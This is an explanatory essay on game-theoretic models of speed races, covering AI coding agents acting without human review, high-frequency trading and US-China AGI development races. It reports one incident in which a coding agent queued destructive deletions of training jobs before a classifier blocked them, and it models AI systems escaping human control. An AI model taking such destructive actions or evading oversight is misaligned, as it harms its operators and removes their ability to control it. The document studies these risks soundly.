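# Game-theoretic models of speed races and stable mutual restraint

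## How a choice of speed becomes a game

A speed race is a contest in which each rival gains by moving faster than the others, but haste raises the chance of an accident that hurts them all. Such races can be modeled with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers used it to study arms races and nuclear deterrence long before they applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and armies now let software act without a person approving each step. The models differ on whether rivals who would all be better off going slowly will do so. Much of the difference comes from the payoffs each model assumes, and a game with two players and two choices is enough to show how.

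### Act now, or wait for a person

Suppose two companies sell competing online services, and each runs AI agents that write code and change live servers. Each company can let its agents act at once or hold every action until an engineer has looked at it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic, describes a coding agent that already offers this choice. Users can approve each action themselves or use "auto mode", in which an automated classifier blocks commands that look destructive or irreversible and lets the rest run. Business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, though teams that choose it may well differ from the rest in other ways.

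A *fast executor* is an AI system that carries out decisions without waiting for human review. A *decision delay* is the time an operator deliberately leaves between a proposed action and its execution so that someone can catch errors. *Restraint* is choosing to move more slowly than one could. It is unilateral if one side does it and mutual if all sides do.

A company that keeps the delay ships less than one that drops it, so each is tempted to drop it, but doing so is dangerous. In one internal incident at Anthropic, an agent had already queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors when the classifier flagged them. An accident like that harms only one company. But an accident caused by one company's haste becomes a *shared disaster*, harming both rivals, if their agents work on the same cloud platform or if one spectacular leak drives customers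 away from the whole product category.

Delaying an action for review makes it safer only if the reviewer is paying attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and swapped one approval prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product, and the testers may have been less attentive because they were guarding only a test environment. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that having someone approve prompts all day adds delay but little safety. Other kinds of review are more effective. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Anthropic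 also still recommends that a person check high-stakes changes to production systems. From here on, "slow" means a delay in which the reviewer catches the dangerous errors.

### Players, payoffs and equilibria

*The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) describes the standard form of a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that assigns each player a number for every combination of strategies. The *players* here are the two companies, not the AI agents, which only carry out the setting a company has picked. A *strategy* is a complete plan of action. When each company chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, its strategy is simply "fast" or "slow". A *payoff* measures how much a player values an outcome, in money or in anything else it cares about. When the outcome depends on chance, the payoff is an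 average weighted by probability, so a 3% chance of losing 10 counts as a loss of 0.3.

A *best reply* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the rival has chosen. A strategy is *dominant* if it is the best reply to everything the rival might do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict the rival's choice. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which one they will choose.

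An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers each of two bank robbers a deal that makes confessing the better choice whatever the partner does. Both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. The literature on that game labels the payoffs with four letters, which can also be used for speed, with slowness as the cooperative choice. Each side gets R (the reward) if both are slow and P (the punishment) if both are fast. If only one side is fast, it gets T (the temptation) and the slow side gets S (the sucker's payoff).

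### An illustrative game

The game below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two sides compete for a prize worth 1. At equal speed they split it evenly. If one is fast and the other slow, the fast side takes a further share *a*, the *speed advantage*, from the slow side, so an advantage of 0.4 turns an even split into 0.9 against 0.1. Speed can also cause a disaster in which each side loses *L*. The probability of disaster is p₁ if one side is fast, p₂ if both are, and zero if neither is.

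| Payoff to one side | Rival slow | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | R = 1/2 | S = 1/2 − a − p₁L |
| Fast | T = 1/2 + a − p₁L | P = 1/2 − p₂L |

The assumption that a disaster affects everyone alike dates back to the first formal models of AI races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which a disaster reduces every firm's payoff to zero, so it can destroy the prize but nothing more. Roussel and colleagues let the cost of a disaster exceed the value of winning, reasoning that an AI system outside human control could do far more harm than losing a race. In the illustrative game, *L* can also exceed the value of winning.

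To find the best replies, start with a slow rival. Speed pays 1/2 + a − p₁L and restraint pays 1/2, so speed is better if

a > p₁L.

The share taken from the rival has to exceed the expected cost of the disaster that one's own haste makes possible. Now let the rival be fast. Speed pays 1/2 − p₂L and restraint pays 1/2 − a − p₁L. Cancel the halves, rearrange, and speed is better if

a > (p₂ − p₁)L.

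The loss on the right is usually smaller than one might expect, because the rival's haste already creates the risk p₁. A side that speeds up against a fast rival weighs only the added risk against the share it keeps.

Social scientists call the difference T − R "greed" and the difference P − S "fear". *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses the words only for these payoff differences, not for anyone's emotions. In the illustrative game, greed equals a − p₁L and fear equals a − (p₂ − p₁)L, so we can call a > p₁L the greed test and a > (p₂ − p₁)L the fear test. Valencia-Romero and Grogan sort two-player games by the signs of greed and fear. The four combinations give four different games, shown here with L = 10, which means each side loses ten times the value of the entire prize in a disaster.

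| a | p₁ | p₂ | T | R | S | P | Greed test | Fear test | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% | 4% | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | met (0.4 > 0.3) | met (0.4 > 0.1) | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.15 | 3% | 4% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | not met (0.15 < 0.3) | met (0.15 > 0.1) | assurance game |
| 0.05 | 3% | 4% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 | not met (0.05 < 0.3) | not met (0.05 < 0.1) | slowness dominant |
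| 0.2 | 1% | 5% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | met (0.2 > 0.1) | not met (0.2 < 0.4) | chicken |

With an advantage of 0.4, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Speed is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so both rush and each gets 0.1, when mutual restraint would have given each 0.5. The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In this example, each side speeds up mainly from fear of being the slow one (0.3) rather than from greed (0.1). This all holds for a single round, but repeated play can change it.

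If the advantage falls to 0.15 and the risks stay the same, the result is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt. A side that speeds up alone now lowers its payoff from 0.5 to 0.35, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Both sides going fast is also an equilibrium, because a side that slows down alone drops from 0.1 to 0.05. Each side's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so trust matters. At an advantage of 0.05, trust is unnecessary, because a side facing a fast rival gets 0.15 by staying slow and only 0.1 by speeding up.

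*Chicken* requires a different pattern of risk. In the last row, one hasty side seldom causes a disaster, but two are five times as dangerous. Each side prefers to be fast if the other is slow. If the other is fast, it prefers to be slow, because that gives it a payoff of 0.2 and rushing too would give it 0. The stable outcomes therefore have one side fast and the other slow. *Social dilemma for 30 years*, a review of the field, also counts one equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, two in chicken, where one side gives way, and two in the stag hunt, where both sides act alike.

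An assurance game needs an advantage above (p₂ − p₁)L and below p₁L, which is possible only if p₂ is less than twice p₁. The second hasty side must therefore add less risk than the first, whereas in chicken it must add more. If the two sides' errors occur independently, at 3% each, p₂ is 5.91%, just under double, and the race is an assurance game only for advantages between 0.291 and 0.3. Almost any other advantage gives either a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which slowness is dominant. So, at least in a game of this shape, anyone who calls a race an assurance game or a game of chicken is making an assumption about how risks combine, often without stating it.

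Only the order of the payoffs matters here, not their exact size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rely on this in their case against rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. Lowering P to 1, to reflect the catastrophic risks of a mutual race, makes that outcome worse but changes nobody's best reply. They then lower T to 3, because a lone racer may not gain the dominance it hopes for, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. This is true only of strict dominance. With T and R tied, racing is still never worse than restraint and is better against a racing rival, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as a weak prisoner's dilemma. Restraint becomes the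 better reply to restraint only if T falls below R.

The illustrative game assumes that speed only moves the prize from one side to the other. That looks doubtful given the 25% gain from auto mode, since in practice speed can also create value. If each fast side produces something extra, worth *v*, then T and P both rise by *v* and both tests get easier to meet. If *v* is greater than p₂L, the two sides prefer a double rush to mutual restraint, so there is no dilemma. Game theorists call this game Deadlock.

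*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has exactly this structure within each round, with T at 2.4, P at 2, R at 1 and S at 0.6. In a single round, two reckless players do better than two careful ones, but unsafe play also builds up a private risk. Over a whole race, two careful players expect 59 points each, while two reckless players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that risk. Once the risk passes about 13%, mutual recklessness leaves both worse off, even though recklessness is still the higher-scoring choice in every round.

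Real rivals are also seldom equals. Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each either race towards AI far beyond human ability or pause. For each state, they work out how harmful a loss of control must be for it to pause if its rival pauses, and for it to pause even if its rival races. These are the greed and fear tests again, solved for the harm from losing control instead of the speed advantage. Because the two states have different thresholds, one can pass a test that the other fails. The frontrunner can then pause because it fears catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a small opportunity to overtake, a situation missing from the table above.

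### Deciding fast and developing fast

The states in that last model choose how fast to *build* AI, while the two companies with coding agents chose how fast to let AI *act*. Both choices involve a rival and a shared risk, so the same four payoffs can describe either one. This makes it easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other without noticing, even though developed capability accumulates, unlike a single decision about how fast to let AI act.

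Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this accumulation explicitly. Two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum (formally, the integral) of its past speeds. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a positive *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed. Two firms that start level with safety and develop at full speed for a year finish half a unit ahead. If both then stop developing, safety takes another year to catch up, and a disaster can still happen during that year.

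*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a model the same economists published two months earlier, instead treats the danger of a future disaster as ending once the firms stop. But in both models the firms keep earning from the technology they have already built, and a pause does not undo past haste.

If the engineer rejects a held action, that action's risk disappears, and the next action is a separate choice. A company that restores human approval runs no new risk from unreviewed actions, whereas an AI developer that pauses still has the model it has already built. Cheating also has different effects, since a month of secret development puts the cheat a month ahead, while a month of secretly skipping review gives it a month's extra output and a setting that its rival can copy the next day. The distinction isn't strict, because customers won through speed may stay, a deleted database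 may be lost permanently, and a better model often carries out actions faster.

Writing on military AI often conflates the speed of developing weapons with the speed of fighting with them. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) lists the acceleration of warfare and the loss of human control separately from the danger that competitors cut corners on testing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing language models, blurs the two speeds in one of its prisoner's dilemmas, where a defence minister must choose between limiting and accelerating strike drones that can kill without human confirmation. A limit might stop laboratories from building such drones, or it might allow them to be built but forbid them to fire without confirmation. The payoffs, and perhaps the game, would differ between the two.

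The US Department of War (2026) blurs the same distinction in its AI strategy, which declares that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", or AI that doesn't quite do what its operators intend. Against a rival presumed to be racing, that amounts to a judgement that the fear test is met. But the strategy calls for measuring both "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time", and it wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. The forces could adopt a model within a month and still require a person to approve its actions, or they could let a five-year-old model act without approval. Because each kind of speed has its own advantage and risks, the judgement could be right about one and wrong about the other.

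## The view that speed races are prisoner's dilemmas

The best evidence for the claim that being faster is better whatever the rival does comes from financial markets. High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second of a price change. Their programs are fast executors in the full sense, because nobody could review an order in that time. These firms race to decide faster, and economists can measure the race from exchanges' records.

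The race is also expensive. In a 2013 draft of their best-known article, Budish, Cramton and Shim describe a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, which the company Spread Networks finished in 2010. It cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5 and made the cable obsolete. The published version, *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015), argues that three milliseconds could be worth so much because the rules of the exchange can give the whole prize to a trader who is only slightly faster.

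### How a public price change starts a race

The model has one security, such as a fund that tracks an index of large US companies, and a public signal of its value, such as the price of a futures contract on the same index. The signal gives the value exactly, and traders can always resell at that value for free. Nobody has private information. Trading firms post quotes, which are standing offers to buy slightly below the value and sell slightly above it. Investors arrive at random and accept these quotes. On each trade, the firm that posted the quote earns half the *spread*, which is the gap between the two prices.

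Suppose a firm is offering to sell the fund at 100.01 when the signal jumps and the fund's value rises from 100 to 100.05. The quote is now stale, and anyone who buys at 100.01 gains four cents at the firm's expense. The firm sends a message to cancel the quote. At the same moment, every other trading firm sends an order to buy, which traders call sniping. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so only the first one succeeds. If N firms see the news at the same instant and have the same equipment, the one that posted the quote loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N, as Budish (2023) explains in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*.

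Firms that post quotes must recover these losses from investors. Let V be the daily value of all the stale quotes and M the amount that investors pay through the spread. Posting quotes earns M − V(N − 1)/N, and sniping earns V/N. Any firm can do either, so competition makes the two equal. This requires M = V, which means that investors pay the full value of the stale quotes.

An example with invented numbers shows where the dilemma comes from. Suppose V is 100 a day, the spread is fixed, and each of five firms can buy the fastest equipment for 15 a day.

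| One firm's daily profit | Other four slow | Other four fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 0 |
| Fast | 85 | 5 |

Suppose five firms compete for a prize of 100, and speed costs each firm that buys it 15. If none buys speed, each gets a fifth of the prize, or 20. If only one does, it wins every race and keeps 85 after paying for speed. If all five do, each still gets 20 but keeps only 5. A firm that stays slow among fast rivals never wins. Every firm therefore buys speed, although all five would be better off if none did. New firms then enter while there is profit left, until total spending on speed uses up roughly the whole prize.

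The firms in this game lose only the money they spend on racing, and that is enough to create a prisoner's dilemma without any shared disaster. Haste may still make errors more likely, since checking code takes time and, as Budish and colleagues point out, the race gives firms a reason to skimp on it.

Unlike in many contests, the speed advantage also doesn't shrink as the firms' speeds converge, because a lead of a microsecond wins the same prize as a lead of a second. At any common speed, each firm therefore still gains by going a little faster. A firm that added even a one-second delay for human review would lose every race it entered. Budish and colleagues therefore propose changing the exchange's rules rather than asking traders for restraint.

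### How large the trading race is

Budish and colleagues tested whether competition reduces the profits from speed by studying one trade from 2005 to 2011, between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500 index. When one price jumps before the other, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed close to 0.08 index points per unit traded, apart from a rise during the 2008 financial crisis. There were about 900 opportunities on an average day, and more when markets were volatile. Budish and colleagues estimated that this trade alone was worth around $75 million a year.

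This is roughly what one would expect if speed is a dominant strategy. Rivals became more than ten times faster, yet being faster than them remained as profitable as before. If competition had reduced the profit per trade, the race might have slowed down by itself.

The overall size of the race is hard to measure from ordinary market data, which record the winning order but not the ones that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in 2015. These include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so they also show the losers of each race.

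A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume. Ending them would cut investors' cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by an estimated 17%.

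The prize across the world's stock markets is estimated at about $5 billion a year. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the estimate is $7 billion. Both the annual and the 2020 figures are extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange.

More recent work is consistent with this picture but adds little to it. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (March 2026) finds that the gaps between successive market events cluster around 29 microseconds. That is about how long an order takes to reach the exchange and appear in the public data, which leaves almost no time for deciding. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines futures trading in Chicago and treats races as the leading explanation for orders that arrive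 microseconds apart, but its public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm this. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma and relies on the London measurements.

Those measurements also raise a problem for the prisoner's dilemma view. The six most successful firms won 82% of the races, mostly at the expense of traders outside the group. A firm that wins a quarter of all races because it is fast may well earn more than it would if everyone were slow, in which case it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Aquilina and colleagues remark that the winners have good reason to defend the present system. The London data measure the prize but not what firms spent to win it, so we can't use them to work out how many of the racers would rather stop. They do show that the temptation to be fast is real, which is the part of the argument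 that matters most for restraint.

### Two states racing to build AGI

The best-known recent argument of this kind about AI concerns development speed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The model needs four quantities:

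- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the probability that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and 1/2. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost that each country bears if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and war between great powers.

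If A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and c = 10, which are again invented numbers, the four payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to one country | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | R = (A + B)/2 = 60 | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c = 26 |
| Accelerated | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c = 74 | P = (A + B)/2 − c = 50 |

Against a rival at baseline, acceleration is better if T exceeds R, which simplifies to

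(1/2 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. Here it is 0.3 × 80 = 24, well above the cost of 10. Against a rival that accelerates, accelerating is better as long as (1/2 − x)(A − B) is above zero, which the model's assumptions guarantee. So both countries accelerate and get 50 each, when they could have had 60 each.

The payoff S makes this a strong case against unilateral restraint. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates drops from 50 to 26 and is no safer, because the rival's haste has already imposed the full cost c on both. In the illustrative game of the previous section, this corresponds to p₂ = p₁, where a second hasty side adds no danger, so the fear test is always met, however terrible the disaster.

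That conclusion comes from an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If two accelerating countries are more likely to cause a catastrophe than one, slowing down alone reduces the risk, and the best reply to a racing rival may change. Acceleration is dominant only if three other things are also true. Coming first must be worth more than coming second, so a country that can cheaply copy the leader has less reason to hurry. Accelerating must improve the odds of winning, which it might not do if an early accident turned the public against the programme. The shared cost, c, must also be small enough. Since x can't fall below zero, the left side of the condition is always less than half of A − B, so even a country almost certain to win by accelerating is in a prisoner's dilemma only if c is less than half the difference between winning and losing.

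In the example, raising c from 10 to 30 lowers T to 54, below the 60 from mutual restraint, and turns the race into an assurance game. Supporters of the prisoner's dilemma view therefore have to argue that governments see the danger from haste as modest compared with the gain from winning. Their perception matters because they act on the payoffs they expect. A government that underestimates c may race even when the true payoffs favour restraint.

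If the judgement is right, a promise to go slowly achieves nothing by itself. An outside authority could change that by penalising any side that goes fast. With the first set of numbers, a penalty above 14 (the gap between T and R) makes restraint the best reply to restraint. A penalty above 24 (the gap between P and S) makes restraint best whatever the rival does. A financial regulator can impose penalties like these on trading firms. No outside authority can do the same to two great powers, so they would have to punish each other.

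### Repeated play

The standard reply to the prisoner's dilemma is that rivals usually meet again. A side tempted to speed up today then has to consider how the other will respond tomorrow, and the rivals can enforce restraint without an outside authority.

The simplest way to do this is a *grim trigger*, a strategy in which a side holds back until the first sign of cheating, then races at full speed forever. Whether it works depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a side puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the contest will end before the next round.

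Suppose both sides follow the grim trigger. A side that keeps to restraint gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A side that cheats gets T once and then P in every later round, because the rival has switched to full speed for good. That is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiply both by 1 − δ, and the requirement becomes R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Solving for δ gives

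δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the illustrative game with a speed advantage of 0.4, T is 0.6, R is 0.5 and P is 0.1, so δ has to be at least 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Cheating gains 0.1 once and then loses 0.4 in every later round. Even a very impatient side that values the next round at only a quarter of this one would do better to stay slow. The threat is also believable, because in a prisoner's dilemma full speed is the best reply to a rival at full speed.

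The more harm mutual racing would do, the less patience the rivals need to sustain restraint. In the terms of that game, the threshold for patience is (a − p₁L)/(a + (p₂ − p₁)L). If haste carried no risk, this would equal 1, and nothing short of perfect patience would sustain restraint, because mutual racing would leave both sides exactly as well off as mutual restraint and so the threat of it would deter nobody.

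The result shows only that restraint *can* last. Both sides going fast in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the derivation does not explain how rivals who are already racing would move to restraint. It also assumes that each side learns of cheating after one round, that neither mistakes honest behaviour for cheating, and that neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would go fast in the last round, because there would be no future restraint to lose. Both would then go fast in the round before it too, since restraint there could not change what happens in the last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

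High-frequency trading is a hard case for this reply. Firms meet in hundreds of races a day, and tomorrow's profits matter almost as much as today's. In the five-firm example, restraint requires a discount factor of at least (85 − 20)/(85 − 5), or about 0.81, and any trading firm's should be well above that. Yet firms kept buying speed, and free entry is one possible explanation. Suppose the five firms agreed to stay slow and a sixth arrived with fast equipment. It would make 85 on its first day. Once the others retaliated, six fast firms would share the prize and earn about 1.7 each, which is still more than the sixth firm would earn by staying out. A grim trigger would not deter that firm, because it has no share of the gains from restraint to lose.

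### When one round can settle the contest

Defection can also be punished only if there is a next round. If there is a 90% chance that the current round decides the contest for good, δ is at most 0.1, and restraint fails in the illustrative game even between perfectly patient rivals. The temptation probably grows as well, because a side that wins for good collects the prize in every later period. If the current round is certain to be the last, δ is zero and the condition becomes T ≤ R, so restraint is impossible in a prisoner's dilemma. A surprise attack that destroys the other side's forces would be a round of this kind. A software company that skips review for a week, by contrast, can usually expect its rival to still be competing the week after.

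Abraham and colleagues build this problem into a repeated version of their model. In each round there is a probability q (p in their notation) that nobody develops AGI and the race continues. Otherwise AGI arrives, the countries collect the payoffs in the table above, and the game ends. Each country also earns returns from ordinary AI progress during the race. If these returns are higher under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration, and the race is likely to last a long time, they outweigh everything else and a grim trigger can hold.

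The effect of a sudden end is easier to see with the interim returns set to zero. A country that keeps to restraint expects R. One that cheats expects T if AGI arrives in that round and P if it doesn't, or (1 − q)T + qP altogether. Restraint is better if

q > (T − R)/(T − P),

which is the grim-trigger condition again, with the chance that the race continues in place of the discount factor. For the numbers used earlier the threshold is 14/24, or about 0.58. The two countries can hold each other to the baseline pace as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round stays below about 42%. As q approaches zero, the condition turns back into the one for a single round, c > (1/2 − x)(A − B), and with those numbers it fails.

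The length of a round, which is the time one country can accelerate before the other finds out and responds, determines how demanding 42% is. If a round lasts a month, AGI would have to be very close for the threat to fail. If it lasts three years, a government that expects AGI within five years might already prefer to cheat.

Even so, the 42% figure probably makes restraint look easier to sustain than it is. In this model, a country's chance of coming first depends only on the pace each side has chosen for the current round, so a country that cheats for one round and then faces retaliation returns to even odds. Real development accumulates, so the cheating country would keep its head start after its rival began to race. This makes cheating more attractive and retaliation a weaker punishment.

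## The view that speed races are assurance games

Some writers argue that rivals race only because each fears falling behind, not out of greed. On their account, each side would rather have no race than win a reckless one. The race is then an assurance game, and restraint can last without a regulator or any threat of punishment, as long as each side expects it of the other.

### Why a lone racer might lose by winning

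Suppose a state can build an AI system far beyond human ability while its rival holds back. Winning safely is worth 1 to it, and a world in which nobody builds the system is worth 0. With probability p the system escapes human control, which costs both states D. Building alone is then worth (1 − p) − pD, so holding back is better if

p > 1/(1 + D).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough to make restraint the best reply to a rival's restraint. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough.

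The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race. A state is in danger of defeat only if its rival might race, so the prospect of defeat adds to fear and not to greed, even if defeat would be intolerable, as people who favour racing often argue. The fear test is still met if a second racer adds no danger, as in the RAND model.

Babic and Wong (2026) apply the stag hunt, another name for the assurance game, to the United States and China. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The stag here stands partly for avoiding joint mistakes, such as escalating after one side overestimates the other or using AI recklessly in a conflict, so their argument covers using AI as well as developing it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, focus on development and argue that mutual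 restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In an assurance game, however, a state can choose only its own restraint, which is rational if it expects the same of its rival.

### When a moratorium is in each state's interest

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the harm at which each state would pause depends on three features of the race to superintelligence. The *capability gap* (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead in things like computing power and research, and it is zero if the states are level. *Technological uncertainty* (σ) is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so a higher σ makes it easier for luck to overturn a lead. The *winner's advantage* (W) runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

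A pausing state can still win in this model, and if it wins, it does so safely. A racing state that wins keeps control with probability s, set at 85%. In return for this risk, a racing state gets a *race boost*, B = (1 − s)/σ, which multiplies its odds of beating a pausing rival by e^B. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing raises an even chance of winning to 82%.

Let C be the cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, and let k be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if

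C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))k/(1 − s) − 1,

and the best reply to a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)k/(1 − s) − 1.

For a mutual pause to be an equilibrium, both states have to meet the first condition. The formulas give these thresholds:

| Situation | Mutual pause is an equilibrium from | Pausing is dominant for both from |
|---|---|---|
| Level states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Same, but more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
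| Same as first row, but W = 0.7 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| Same as first row, but a gap of 0.1 | C = 2.8 | C = 13.4 |

In the first row, a moratorium fails if C is below 1.6, because each state would race even if it knew the other would pause. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as they are in one of Fudenberg and Koh's dynamic models. This middle range is wide because a second racer adds little danger, raising the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 15%.

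More uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain, since hurrying achieves less when the outcome depends more on luck. A capability gap makes a pause harder to sustain, because the laggard has more to gain from racing. With a gap of 0.1, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning if both pause. It will join a pause once C reaches 0.4, because racing would mostly endanger a victory it was likely to get anyway. The laggard won't join until C reaches 2.8, because in most cases where it could win by racing, it would otherwise lose.

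Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two states are tied. Their formulas support this only for the frontrunner. The laggard's threshold keeps rising as the gap widens, so a mutual pause is easiest between equals. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, also argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, but for a different reason, which is that a truce preserves the existing balance of power.

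### How much trust restraint requires

Restraint can be an equilibrium and still be a bad bet. Take the illustrative game again, and let x be the probability that the rival stays slow. Slowness pays xR + (1 − x)S on average, and speed pays xT + (1 − x)P. Slowness is better if

x > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

This is the *trust threshold*. P − S is the fear term from before, and R − T is what a side loses by rushing against a slow rival. With risks of 3% and 4%, a disaster that reduces a side's payoff by 10, and a speed advantage of a, fear is a − 0.1 and the loss from rushing alone is 0.3 − a, so the threshold is (a − 0.1)/0.2. If the speed advantage is 0.15, staying slow is better when the rival is more than 25% likely to stay slow. If the advantage is 0.25, that probability has to be more than 75%.

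Mutual restraint gives each side 0.5 in both cases, and a double rush gives each 0.1. The gain from cooperating is therefore the same, and the cases differ only in the payoffs when one side rushes and the other doesn't. Advocates of cooperation often point out how much both sides would gain from restraint, but neither side can judge from that gain whether it is safe to show restraint first.

A choice is *risk dominant* if it is better for a side that thinks its rival equally likely to be fast or slow. Slowness is risk dominant if the trust threshold is below one half, which here means an advantage below 0.2, or in general below p₂L/2, half the expected loss from a double rush. If the advantage is larger, a side with no idea what its rival will do does better being fast, even though both would prefer the slow equilibrium. Risk dominance can also predict behaviour. *Arms Races and Negotiations*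 (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) cites a 1993 result by Carlsson and van Damme, who found conditions under which players who each see the payoffs with some error end up making the risk-dominant choice.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The confidence a state needs depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be. In the moratorium model, with level states and the settings of the first row, a state that considers losing control twice as bad as winning is good has to be 79% sure that its rival will pause. If it considers losing control three times as bad, it has to be 48% sure, and at five times, only 20%. A state can therefore shift towards restraint without trusting its rival more, if it comes to see losing control as worse.

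The harm from losing the race had no effect on greed, but it does affect the trust threshold. In the simple calculation that opened the argument, with D at 9, p at 20%, and two racers with equal chances, the threshold is 44% if the harm from losing is 1 and rises to 62% if it is 3.

### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether a small initial risk could grow in this way between two rational players who understand their predicament. He was writing about attacking first, which is closer to the speed of acting than to the speed of development.

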